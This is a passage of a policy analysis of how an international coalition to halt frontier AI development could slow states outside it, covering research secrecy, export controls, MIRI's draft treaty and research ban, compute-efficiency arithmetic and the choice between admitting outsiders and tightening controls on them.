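The easiest way for states outside the agreement to learn efficient training methods is to read published research. The leading American companies already withhold a lot, including most details of how they built models such as GPT-4, but Barnett notes that frontier companies still publish research on distributed training, which spreads one run over many small clusters. Chinese developers publish more. DeepSeek's report on V3 explained how its engineers coped with slow connections between chips, a problem that an outside state with inferior chips would also have.

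It is hard to say how much time this secrecy has gained. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained o1 to reason, and DeepSeek released a comparable model about four months later. DeepSeek is unusually capable, and a weaker team might have needed much longer.

Open code and weights are more useful than a paper, because an outsider can run them without working out details the paper omits. Governments have hardly restricted them. In January 2025 the US government announced that companies would need a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Caixin's *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) reports the government's argument that sending such models abroad, even to an ally, made it more likely that countries such as China would get them. The rule did not cover published weights, and the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, before companies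 had to comply.

Staff take what they know with them when they move. The Chinese company Manus attracted great interest in early 2025 with an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself. That summer it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Rong (2026) reports in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* that Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks, that the government prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and that Manus announced in August that it would stay independent. So a government can sometimes undo a sale even after the staff have left the country. Stopping the same engineers from resigning one at a time and taking jobs elsewhere would be much harder.

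Theft is the least understood channel, because a thief can copy information while the owner keeps the original. Companies guard their models' weights, though Barnett points out that ordinary training leaves many copies of them on many different chips. Training methods are harder to guard because they may fit into a few pages of notes, while the weights of a leading model may take up a terabyte, and a security team can watch for transfers of that size. One employee of a contractor defeated the secrecy around centrifuges.

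Outsiders can also distill a model that they pay to use. Companies' terms of service forbid this, but Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of doing it anyway, through millions of exchanges with its models. MIRI's draft treaty would let non-parties go on using models in coalition countries, though its commentary mentions cutting them off as a further step. If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of three to five, in line with Ho's guess, and the compute requirement falls tenfold a year, stopping distillation completely would gain the coalition about six to eight months.

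### American export and secrecy law

American export controls apply to technical knowledge as well as to goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States is treated as exporting it and may need a licence first. The government could extend these controls to training methods, but this would disrupt American AI companies, which employ many foreign researchers and might then need licences to share code with them.

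The rules do not cover published information or most university research intended for publication, so they work best on methods that companies already keep secret. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests going further and making it illegal to publish certain AI research without an export licence.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government put a secrecy order on a patent application, which can bar the inventor from publishing or even using the invention. Officials have issued hundreds of these orders on cryptography over the decades. The orders would miss most of the AI research that matters, because they apply only to patent applications. A company can keep a training method secret without filing for a patent, and a researcher who wants to share one can post it online.

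Nuclear law is stricter. In the United States, information about making atomic weapons has been secret by default since 1946, from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen with no government contract. An AI agreement that tried to stop new methods from spreading would need a similar rule, and the government would have to apply it to a field where people get jobs by publishing quickly.

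### China's draft controls

China has proposed the broadest controls on AI know-how so far. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry published a draft list of 40 technologies to add to the country's export controls. Of these, 23 concern AI, including models, agents and computing clusters.

The draft would ban some exports completely. These include methods for generating malicious software with AI and the core technology of models trained on especially sensitive national data. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) adds some ways of designing stacked AI chips. Other exports would need a licence. According to Rong, the core technology of a large model would fall into this group if the model met any one of three conditions:

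- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world

The exemptions matter more to a coalition than the thresholds do. The controls would not apply to anything already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Rong lists three Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. The controls would not cover the open releases of the first two, but they would cover ERNIE 5.0, because Baidu has kept it closed.

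A developer could also make AI technology public after the rules took effect. A commerce ministry spokesperson said that open-sourcing it would get automatic licences, with approval more or less on filing, and that the same would apply to joint research using resources abroad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the controls leave out access through apps, websites and programming interfaces. Foreign customers could therefore still distill Chinese models.

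These rules would therefore do little for a coalition that wanted to slow outsiders down. They would stop a Chinese company from selling an unpublished method to a foreign buyer, but not from publishing it. The compute condition also misses efficiency research almost by definition. If a company found a way to match a 10^26 FLOP model with 10^24 FLOP, the new method would be far more useful to an outsider, yet the 10^24 FLOP model would fall under the controls only if it was enormous or ranked in the top ten.

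This does not make the draft a failure by the ministry's own standards, since the ministry wants to prevent misuse and keep valuable technology at home while Chinese models win customers abroad. The draft's most useful feature for a future agreement may be its registration requirement. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology, license it for use abroad or pass control of it to a foreign owner. They must state who will receive it, in which country and for what purpose. If the government keeps good records, it will know which foreign organisations have acquired unpublished Chinese methods by these routes.

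The exemption for open releases may not last. In July, Reuters reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says that leaders of Chinese AI companies reported no pressure to close their models, but suggests that the consensus for openness may be weaker than they believed. Companies have an interest in preserving that consensus. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that, before the October draft, they had warned regulators that tighter controls could slow innovation and drive away users abroad.

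### MIRI's research ban

Scher and colleagues would stop research into new methods, whereas export controls let it continue and try to contain the results. They call research restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that if a treaty limits only compute, capabilities will keep rising through better methods. They worry especially about sudden advances, which might come with little warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress if efficiency triples each year.

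The draft treaty restricts research that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or sharply reduce the compute needed to train it. It also restricts research on distributed training that could evade inspectors, better ways of making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, stays legal. A division of the coalition's technical body would sort restricted research into two classes, one that parties must monitor and one they must prohibit.

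The ban also covers helping with prohibited research. Parties may not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it in any country. For example, if a company in one country hires an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third, each of the three governments would be responsible for stopping its part. These "do-not-assist" duties would still apply to people who move to another country. MIRI wants researchers to know that they risk arrest for dangerous work even if they do it in a non-party state, and suggests discouraging people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to such states.

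Each party would first set up a domestic agency that knows the researchers in nearby fields, tells them which research is restricted and punishes violations. The agency would also provide a secure way to report accidental prohibited discoveries. To reassure each other, the United States and China could interview former AI researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from restricted research. Whistleblowers would get protection and, if necessary, asylum.

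The draft's list of approved methods for larger training runs would also help, because an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence of restricted research. Listing approved methods is sensible because a list of banned ones would show outsiders what to try. But this check catches only people who use a new method in a fairly large run, and many methods can be discovered with just eight H100s, as Barnett's list of innovations showed.

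The coalition can interview only people it can reach, and some researchers might move abroad. Barnett also warns that a government which keeps inspectors out of its military data centres might keep them out of a classified research programme. Its rivals would have to worry about such a programme whether or not it existed.

### Whether the outsiders' gain can fall from tenfold to threefold

Suppose a state outside the agreement has a thousandth of the compute it needs, and its stock of chips stays constant. If training efficiency improves tenfold each year, the state would have enough compute in 3 years. Slowing the improvement to threefold a year would lengthen the wait to 6.3 years.

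Secrecy alone is unlikely to achieve this. If the parties keep inventing methods and each one leaks after a delay, the outsider finishes later by the length of that delay. The coalition would therefore have to keep every important method secret for 3.3 years to get the same result. Union Carbide thought that secrecy about centrifuges was worth two or three years of delay, and the method for training reasoning models stayed secret for about four months.

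A research ban has a better chance, because the parties would produce nothing new to leak and the outsider would depend on its own discoveries. The nanoGPT competition, where entrants use eight H100s, provides a little evidence of how fast a small community with few chips can improve. Gundlach estimates the gain there at about 1.6-fold a year, or 2.2-fold with better data. A national programme might improve faster because it could employ people full-time and test larger models, but under a ban it could not read new research from the rest of the field, as the entrants could. Threefold a year is therefore plausible for an isolated state if human researchers do the work.

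Keeping efficiency research from non-parties would not slow them immediately. They would start with a large backlog of published methods and public data, and a non-party that had been behind could improve quickly just by learning from work already published.

The strongest reason to think a ban could work is that few people can do this research well. The drafters counted 2,708 contributors named in reports by six leading developers. They estimated that the top companies have around 5,000 technical staff in total, allowing for companies that publish no such lists. The number who matter most may be much smaller. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with an enormous computing budget to build a frontier model.

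*If Anyone Builds It* predicts that legal penalties would deter almost all potential researchers, because most people do not want to break the law. It also suggests paying researchers to do other work, as the United States did with Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. Paying 5,000 people $1 million each would cost $5 billion a year, which two large governments could afford, although some of the best researchers now earn far more. Without such an offer, a ban would put thousands of experts out of work just as non-parties were looking for staff. MIRI concedes that even a few researchers who moved to non-parties could make a disproportionate difference.

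Many people besides today's leading researchers could probably make progress on efficiency if they had to. Tens of thousands attend the main AI conferences. Knowing that a result is possible also makes it much easier to reproduce, as the quick imitations of o1 and AlphaFold 2 suggest. The experiments need little compute. Sixteen H100s could repeat the largest training run in Patel and Han's study of data and training recipes in 26 minutes, or about 55 times a day. A state could probably run a useful research programme in an ordinary office building. Researchers with so few chips would struggle to learn which methods work in large models, but they would find some that do.

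AI systems that do research are a bigger threat to the ban. If they replace human researchers, an interview programme would no longer work, and a state with no experts could run as many copies as its chips allow. Scher and colleagues want the halt to come before anyone builds such systems, because the draft has no good way to deal with them afterwards. Inspectors can distinguish training from running a finished model fairly well, but it would be much harder to tell whether a running model is designing a better training method or writing ordinary software.

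AI systems do a growing share of the research at leading companies, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. The drafters' judgement in August 2025 that running existing models would not obviously advance AI research much is therefore out of date. A permitted cluster of sixteen H100s has enough memory to run a leading open-weight model, and could do so without any inspector knowing.

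Such a small cluster could not run many copies of an AI system at once, and the copies would compete with experiments for the same chips. METR also found no clear acceleration in the public records for training small models. But if AI systems doubled the pace of an outsider's research, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, and the ban would achieve almost nothing. A ban signed in 2025 might have kept the gain near threefold for several years. The effect of a ban signed today would depend on how much research can be done by models the public already has, which nobody has measured well.

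### Objections to restricting research

Many methods that make training more efficient have other uses, so any definition will be disputed. *If Anyone Builds It* gives FlashAttention as an example of algorithmic progress, but faster calculations can help a hospital's image-reading program as well as a general-purpose model. The drafters would have officials decide such cases and revise the boundary as the field changes. This is workable, since officials already do something similar for nuclear secrets, but researchers would have to wait for rulings and some harmless work would stop. Outsiders could also learn from the rulings which ideas were promising.

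Safety research is especially difficult to separate from efficiency research. In 2022 OpenAI used human feedback to train language models to follow instructions, a method that safety researchers had helped to develop. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. A strict ban might have prohibited that work. The draft lets the technical body make exceptions for safety evaluations. Researchers could also keep studying existing models, but could not test new training methods on more capable ones. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think nobody yet knows how to make much more capable systems safe, and that a long halt would give researchers time to find out.

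A ban on teaching and publishing would also conflict with freedom of speech. American law on the question is unsettled. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such secrecy was constitutional. In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley*, a dispute over encryption exports, that the constitution protects computer source code as speech. A government could avoid some of these problems by starting with research funding and employment instead of censorship. Scientists could also restrain themselves, as biologists did in 1975 when they agreed at a conference in Asilomar, California, not to carry out certain genetic experiments. *If Anyone Builds It* doubts that AI researchers would do the same soon, given how much money and admiration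 they get for advances.

Some critics fear that tracking researchers and inspecting their work would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues agree that officials could abuse these powers. They propose to define the powers narrowly and use them openly, and argue that a few people controlling a superintelligence would be far more dangerous. This reply will satisfy only readers who think superintelligence is a real prospect. Even those readers might hesitate to let two governments with very different ideas about free speech interview each other's scientists.

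Excluded states are likely to see the restrictions as an attempt to keep them behind. When the United States announced its January 2025 controls, China's commerce ministry said they would seriously harm companies around the world, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules* (2025). In October 2026, China objected to American sanctions on Chinese AI companies, as Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported. That same month, it presented its own export controls as compatible with helping poorer countries build up AI. If China joined a coalition that withheld training methods from those countries, it would have to abandon part of that position.

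Resentment could also make the policy less effective, because a state that expects never to receive new methods has more reason to fund its own research. MIRI would address this by sharing the benefits of AI but not the methods, offering the use of supervised chips and safe applications to states that join. A state that mainly wants better medical software or translation might well accept, but one that wants to build its own models would still have to give that up.

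## Admitting more states or tightening controls

As training gets cheaper, a coalition can tighten controls on the states outside it or admit them. Tightening controls means denying those states chips and chipmaking equipment, monitoring them closely, and penalising or disrupting forbidden projects. Admitting them means offering supervised computing and technical aid in return for inspections. Most proposals combine the two. Tighter controls increase the time an outside state needs to build a dangerous model. Once a state is admitted, the coalition no longer has to rely on that delay, provided that inspectors can verify what the state does.

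### MIRI's case for starting without everyone

MIRI argues that an agreement can work before every country has joined, because a coalition that controls the chip supply chain can keep most outsiders from training advanced models and can detect and disrupt the rest. But it expects outsiders to cause problems even if they never build anything dangerous. The parties would have to pay to monitor them, and a party could secretly move forbidden research to their territory. Companies outside the coalition could also spend less on safety and undercut companies inside it, which would then lobby their governments not to join.

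States that stay out could face severe penalties. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines for making them, to a non-party. They would also need the coalition's permission to sell it any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which covers the processors in most phones and laptops. MIRI proposes also banning imports of outsiders' AI services and restricting raw materials.

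If a state began a forbidden project, parties could move from sanctions and visa bans to cyberattacks, chip seizures and, as a last resort, military strikes. A party that took such action would have to state publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. The other parties would agree not to retaliate, and the Executive Council would review the action.

The main inducement to join is access to chips, since the coalition would normally approve sales between member states. MIRI also suggests letting them use the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful applications. Monitoring is most expensive at the beginning, when many states are outside the agreement and few share the work, so MIRI expects the United States and China to carry much of the burden. Under the draft, only members of the Executive Council would fund the regular budget, which should make joining cheaper for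 small countries.

MIRI concedes that a pause without global coverage cannot remove the risk entirely, and that the agreement gets harder to enforce the longer governments wait. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it immediately, but they warned that advances in AI could weaken it, and there has been another year of such advances since.

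### The time a cut in compute buys

If the coalition tightens controls enough to cut an outsider's compute by a factor of F, and the outsider's stock of chips is otherwise constant, the formula for T adds ln F / ln g years to the outsider's wait.

| Share of compute removed | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 8 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| Nine tenths | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
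| 99% | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |

Each further delay of the same length requires cutting the outsider's chip stock by the same factor again. Suppose an outsider has 10,000 H100s and the compute requirement falls tenfold a year. To keep the outsider equally far from a dangerous model, the coalition would have to reduce that stock to 1,000 chips after one year, 100 after two and 10 after three. The first cut might mean closing one large data centre, but the third would mean finding 90 chips that could be in any office building. The same three cuts would be enough for a little over six years at g = 3, but only 20 months at g = 60.

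Stopping new supplies is easier than removing chips, because customs officers and chipmakers can do much of it. If an outsider has a thousandth of the compute it needs and doubles its stock every year, stopping that growth completely would delay it by 2.4 years at g = 3 and by eight months at g = 10.

Tighter controls might gain more time than this against a state that has to invent its own methods. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, efficiency improves at a rate proportional to the growth in compute, and the paper estimates past efficiency gains at about 3.5-fold a year. If controls slowed the growth of a state's compute from fourfold to twofold a year, halving its exponential growth rate, its efficiency gain would fall to about 1.9-fold a year. Closing a thousandfold shortfall would then take more than five years, compared with three and a half at the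 old rate of efficiency improvement. The model assumes that research depends on compute alone, so it does not apply to a state that can copy others' methods or whose AI systems greatly speed up its research.

Threats of force also become less useful as training gets cheaper. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence can hold back AI development only for a while, because developers will eventually be able to work without big data centres. A government can threaten to bomb a site with 290,000 chips, but it may never find 290 chips in a single room. The paper also warns that a missile attack on a data centre could lead to nuclear escalation.

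### What admission buys

The coalition's deadline depends on which outside state could train a dangerous model first. Suppose that at signing, training such a model would take 290,000 H100s running for a hundred days, and that three states remain outside with constant stocks of 29,000, 2,900 and 290 H100s. At g = 3, they could train the model in a hundred days after 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 years. Admitting the state with the most chips would move the deadline from 2.1 to 4.2 years. Destroying nine tenths of that state's chips would delay the deadline by the same amount, but admitting the state would not have to be repeated. Admitting only the other two states would leave the deadline at 2.1 years.

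In general, admitting the strongest outsider gains the coalition ln(K1/K2) / ln g years, where K1 is that state's compute and K2 is the next strongest outsider's. If K2 were half of K1, the gain at g = 3 would be under eight months. Once many outsiders have similar amounts of compute, the coalition therefore has to admit them as a group to gain much time.

A larger membership also makes the agreement harder to run. Each new member needs inspectors, and each new seat on the Executive Council adds a veto. If each council member had a 90% chance of accepting a proposed cut in the compute limits, independently of the others, two members would both accept it 81% of the time, but ten would all accept it only 35% of the time. Scher and colleagues avoid much of this problem by keeping the council small and giving ordinary parties no veto. This makes decisions quicker, but it gives other countries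 less reason to regard the agreement as theirs.

A new member could also leave. If a state with 1,000 H100s joined, bought 100,000 more and then withdrew with all of them, its wait would be about 4.2 years shorter at g = 3 than if it had never joined. The state might well ignore the draft's rule that departing states give up their large clusters. Scher and colleagues worry more about chipmaking equipment, because a state could use it for many years after leaving. The whole council would therefore have to approve any sale of that equipment, even to a member.

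It would be safer to offer new members remote access to chips than the chips themselves. Barnett already recommends that governments limit small buyers' direct purchases and promote remote access instead, which would keep the hardware in a few large data centres. A new member could then run medical or translation software on chips in another country. If it left the agreement, it would lose the service and keep nothing that could train a model.

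States can also accept inspections without becoming members. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear treaty, but it lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, which would be important because most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan. It might also suit a government that would accept inspectors but could not get a treaty through its parliament.

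### Which states matter next

The coalition would need Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands from the start because of their role in the chip supply chain. The next states to bring in are those with enough chips and skill to train a dangerous model soon. As before, the table assumes that training such a model takes 10^27 FLOP when the agreement is signed. It calculates the cost of the chips from Scher and colleagues' 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s.

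| Fall in required compute | H100s for a 100-day run | Cost of chips | Date at g = 3 | Date at g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 290,000 | $9 billion | At signing | At signing |
| 10-fold | 29,000 | $900 million | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 100-fold | 2,900 | $90 million | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| 1,000-fold | 290 | $9 million | 6.3 years | 3 years |

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) gives a count of computing clusters by country from October 2025. (This is Adrien Abecassis of the Paris Peace Forum, not the David Abecassis who co-wrote MIRI's draft.) The United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s, China had 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 between them. The count includes only clusters that Epoch AI had identified, a small part of the world's stock, so the true figures are much higher. It still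 suggests that the first row of the table contained two countries.

The next row would add several more. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 accelerators, roughly as fast as H100s, and could complete the smaller run in about four months. Japan's Noetra project plans a cluster of about 27,500 of Nvidia's much faster Rubin chips, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The European Union opened a tender in July 2026 for up to seven AI "gigafactories". Abecassis and colleagues had expected five of them by 2027, each with more than 100,000 chips, but that now looks optimistic.

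South Korea may have the most relevant experience. By its government's count, it produced eight notable AI models in 2025 and four more in the first half of 2026, while the United States produced 59 in 2025 and China 35. Brookings considers the South Korean models impressive for the resources involved, though not as good as the best American and Chinese ones.

Other countries could try to bring back researchers who have emigrated. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Many of the 87 may now live in the United States, so the figure measures how many researchers these countries might persuade to return and overstates the skill they already have.

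In the third row, a country needs only one medium-sized commercial data centre. The list would then include countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, where the government could seize foreign companies' chips. In the last row, the chips cost less than many public buildings, and skill is the main remaining obstacle. At g = 10, a coalition that had to satisfy a handful of governments at signing might have to deal with nearly every government three years later.

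### Bargaining with late joiners

A government can ask more for joining an agreement as its prospects outside improve. Suppose it expects its own advanced model to be worth $100 billion when finished in 6.3 years. If it discounts future gains by 10% a year, that prospect is worth about $55 billion today. Four years later it is worth $80 billion, so the coalition has to offer more or threaten heavier penalties. These amounts are invented, but the coalition would face the same problem with any government that wanted such a model. A government that expected to lose control of the model would put little value on it, and Scher and colleagues expect most countries to sign once they understand the risks.

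As the coalition grows, outsiders could lose access to more markets, so penalties become more serious. But diplomacy adds members slowly, and at g = 10 an outsider's position improves much faster than the coalition grows. The last few states to join would also know that everyone else's restraint depended on them.

States also have to be able to believe promises of supervised computing. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order. Brookings cites this as a reason for middle powers, such as Japan, South Korea and European countries, not to depend wholly on American AI. A government that remembers the episode will put less trust in any offer of computing that Washington could withdraw.

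Brookings suggests that these countries jointly buy reserves of accelerators, support chipmakers such as Japan's Rapidus, and keep open-weight models as a fallback. These would be sensible precautions for them, but a problem for a coalition they had not joined. Stockpiling is the greater danger, because a government can buy chips within months, while building a new chip industry would probably take more than a decade. Tighter controls, or even rumours of them, could therefore increase the outsiders' stock of chips before reducing it.

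Outsiders can also pool their chips. If n states with equal stocks train one model together, they reach a given capability ln n / ln g years sooner than any of them could alone. For six states, that is 1.6 years at g = 3 and nine months at g = 10, if they can combine their chips without losing much efficiency. Abecassis and colleagues propose such a partnership, modelled partly on the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus, so that its members can build advanced models without depending on either superpower. They want the project to develop AI responsibly, but its clusters could also train a dangerous model. A partnership might be easier to admit than six separate programmes, because the coalition could negotiate with one organisation and inspect fewer sites.

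Middle powers would have less leverage if the United States and China cooperated. Forethought advises them to take advantage of America's need for their help in beating China, but an agreement between the two countries would largely remove that need. Middle powers therefore have a reason to settle their terms before such an agreement, and perhaps to obstruct it if they expect a poor deal.

The United States and China are currently recruiting for rival groups. Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains, had 24 signatories by September 2026, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union. China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization began in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan joined both. In August, Reuters reported on a draft letter in which the US State Department would tell countries that they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives"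 whose expectations conflict with it. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. A joint coalition would need to let countries combine memberships, since its members would come from both groups.

### Doubts about exclusion and about broad membership

Toner objects to nonproliferation because controls on a fixed capability have to reach more people every year. The same objection applies to relying on exclusion. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) agrees that this is a serious difficulty while the leaders keep advancing. It proposes halting the leaders too, and compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the one between the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. A halt would reduce the difficulty but not remove it, because outsiders could still learn from published work.

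Exclusion can also make export controls look illegitimate. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that the established multilateral control regimes do not single out countries, and warns that controls aimed at particular states undermine those regimes. The coalition could reply that it distinguishes between states only by whether they accept inspections. That would be convincing only if any state could join on published terms and the United States and China accepted inspections as thorough as everyone else's.

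Others doubt that broad membership is workable. Barnett expects coordination to become harder as AI development spreads, because there will be more governments to satisfy and fewer of them will follow Washington or Beijing. Large treaties can also have poor compliance. The 194 parties to the Paris Agreement on climate change had to submit new emissions plans by February 2025. By September only 57 had done so, according to Finke (2026) in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

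The Paris Agreement may be too pessimistic a comparison, because it lets each country choose its own target and has no inspectors who can enter a power station. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has almost as many members and does have inspectors, and only North Korea has left it. Inspections seem to matter more than the number of members. But AI inspectors would have to find clusters much smaller than a nuclear plant, so the coalition would gain little by admitting a state whose smaller sites it could not check.

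A single state outside the agreement can also weaken the members' commitment to it. Finke imagines an agreement among China and the NATO countries in which a state that did not sign suddenly obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit. The members would want to be free to respond, so Finke recommends letting them withdraw with only four months' notice, rather than the twelve required by the draft by Scher and colleagues. Four months is about how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build. If no such outsider existed, Finke would not include a right to withdraw. Wide membership would therefore let the coalition bind its members more tightly, an advantage that the formula for T does not capture.

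### Scheduling both responses

Finke proposes that the agreement run for five years, with a possible two-year extension, while a new organisation works out when it would be safe to relax the limits. Five years may suit a decision about ending the agreement, but it is far too long to wait between reviews of membership, because the required compute would fall 243-fold in that time at g = 3 and 100,000-fold at g = 10. The conference that Scher and colleagues would hold every three years is also too infrequent for reviewing membership.

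A better rule would be to review membership each time the required compute has fallen by a factor of three, and at least once a year. That would mean reviews every year at g = 3, every six months at g = 10 and every three months at g = 60. The technical body would estimate g from its tests of permitted models. The yearly minimum is needed because those tests would miss secret methods.

At each review, the technical body would estimate T for every state still outside, and a short T would trigger an offer of admission. The coalition might need a year to negotiate. The draft treaty then gives parties 120 days to register their clusters, but the smallest ones are hard to find and could take much longer. Talks should therefore begin while T is still at least three years. At g = 3, the coalition would have to approach any state with more than 1/27 of the necessary compute, or about 11,000 H100s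 in the example above. At g = 10, the threshold falls to a thousandth, or 290 H100s. If efficiency improves that fast, the coalition cannot admit states in stages and would have to invite nearly every state at signing.

The same estimates could trigger tighter controls. Members should refuse to sell chips to outsiders from the first day, because this is the cheapest control and prevents the most growth. If a state had not agreed to join within a year of receiving an offer, members could stop renting it computing power and ban imports of its AI services. They would use seizure and force only if they had credible evidence of a forbidden project, since a short T means only that a state could train a dangerous model. Publishing these steps in advance would give outsiders time to avoid them, and would make it harder for a member to abandon the controls when its trade was at stake.

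A treaty that names the danger of an outsider catching up might also help keep members from leaving. International law sometimes lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee, and Finke thinks an outsider catching up could qualify. A member would find it harder to call that event unforeseen if the treaty already described it and set out a response.

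The coalition should set its terms of admission before it needs them. They could include a guaranteed amount of supervised computing, a limit on each new member's costs, and a rule that neither the United States nor China could cut off a compliant member on its own. To discourage states from holding out for a better offer, the coalition could promise to give all earlier members any concession it makes to a late joiner. It would then have more to lose by making concessions, so its refusal to bargain would be more believable. But the promise could also prevent a worthwhile deal if the last state outside was months from a dangerous model and wanted something the coalition could give to one state but not to every member.
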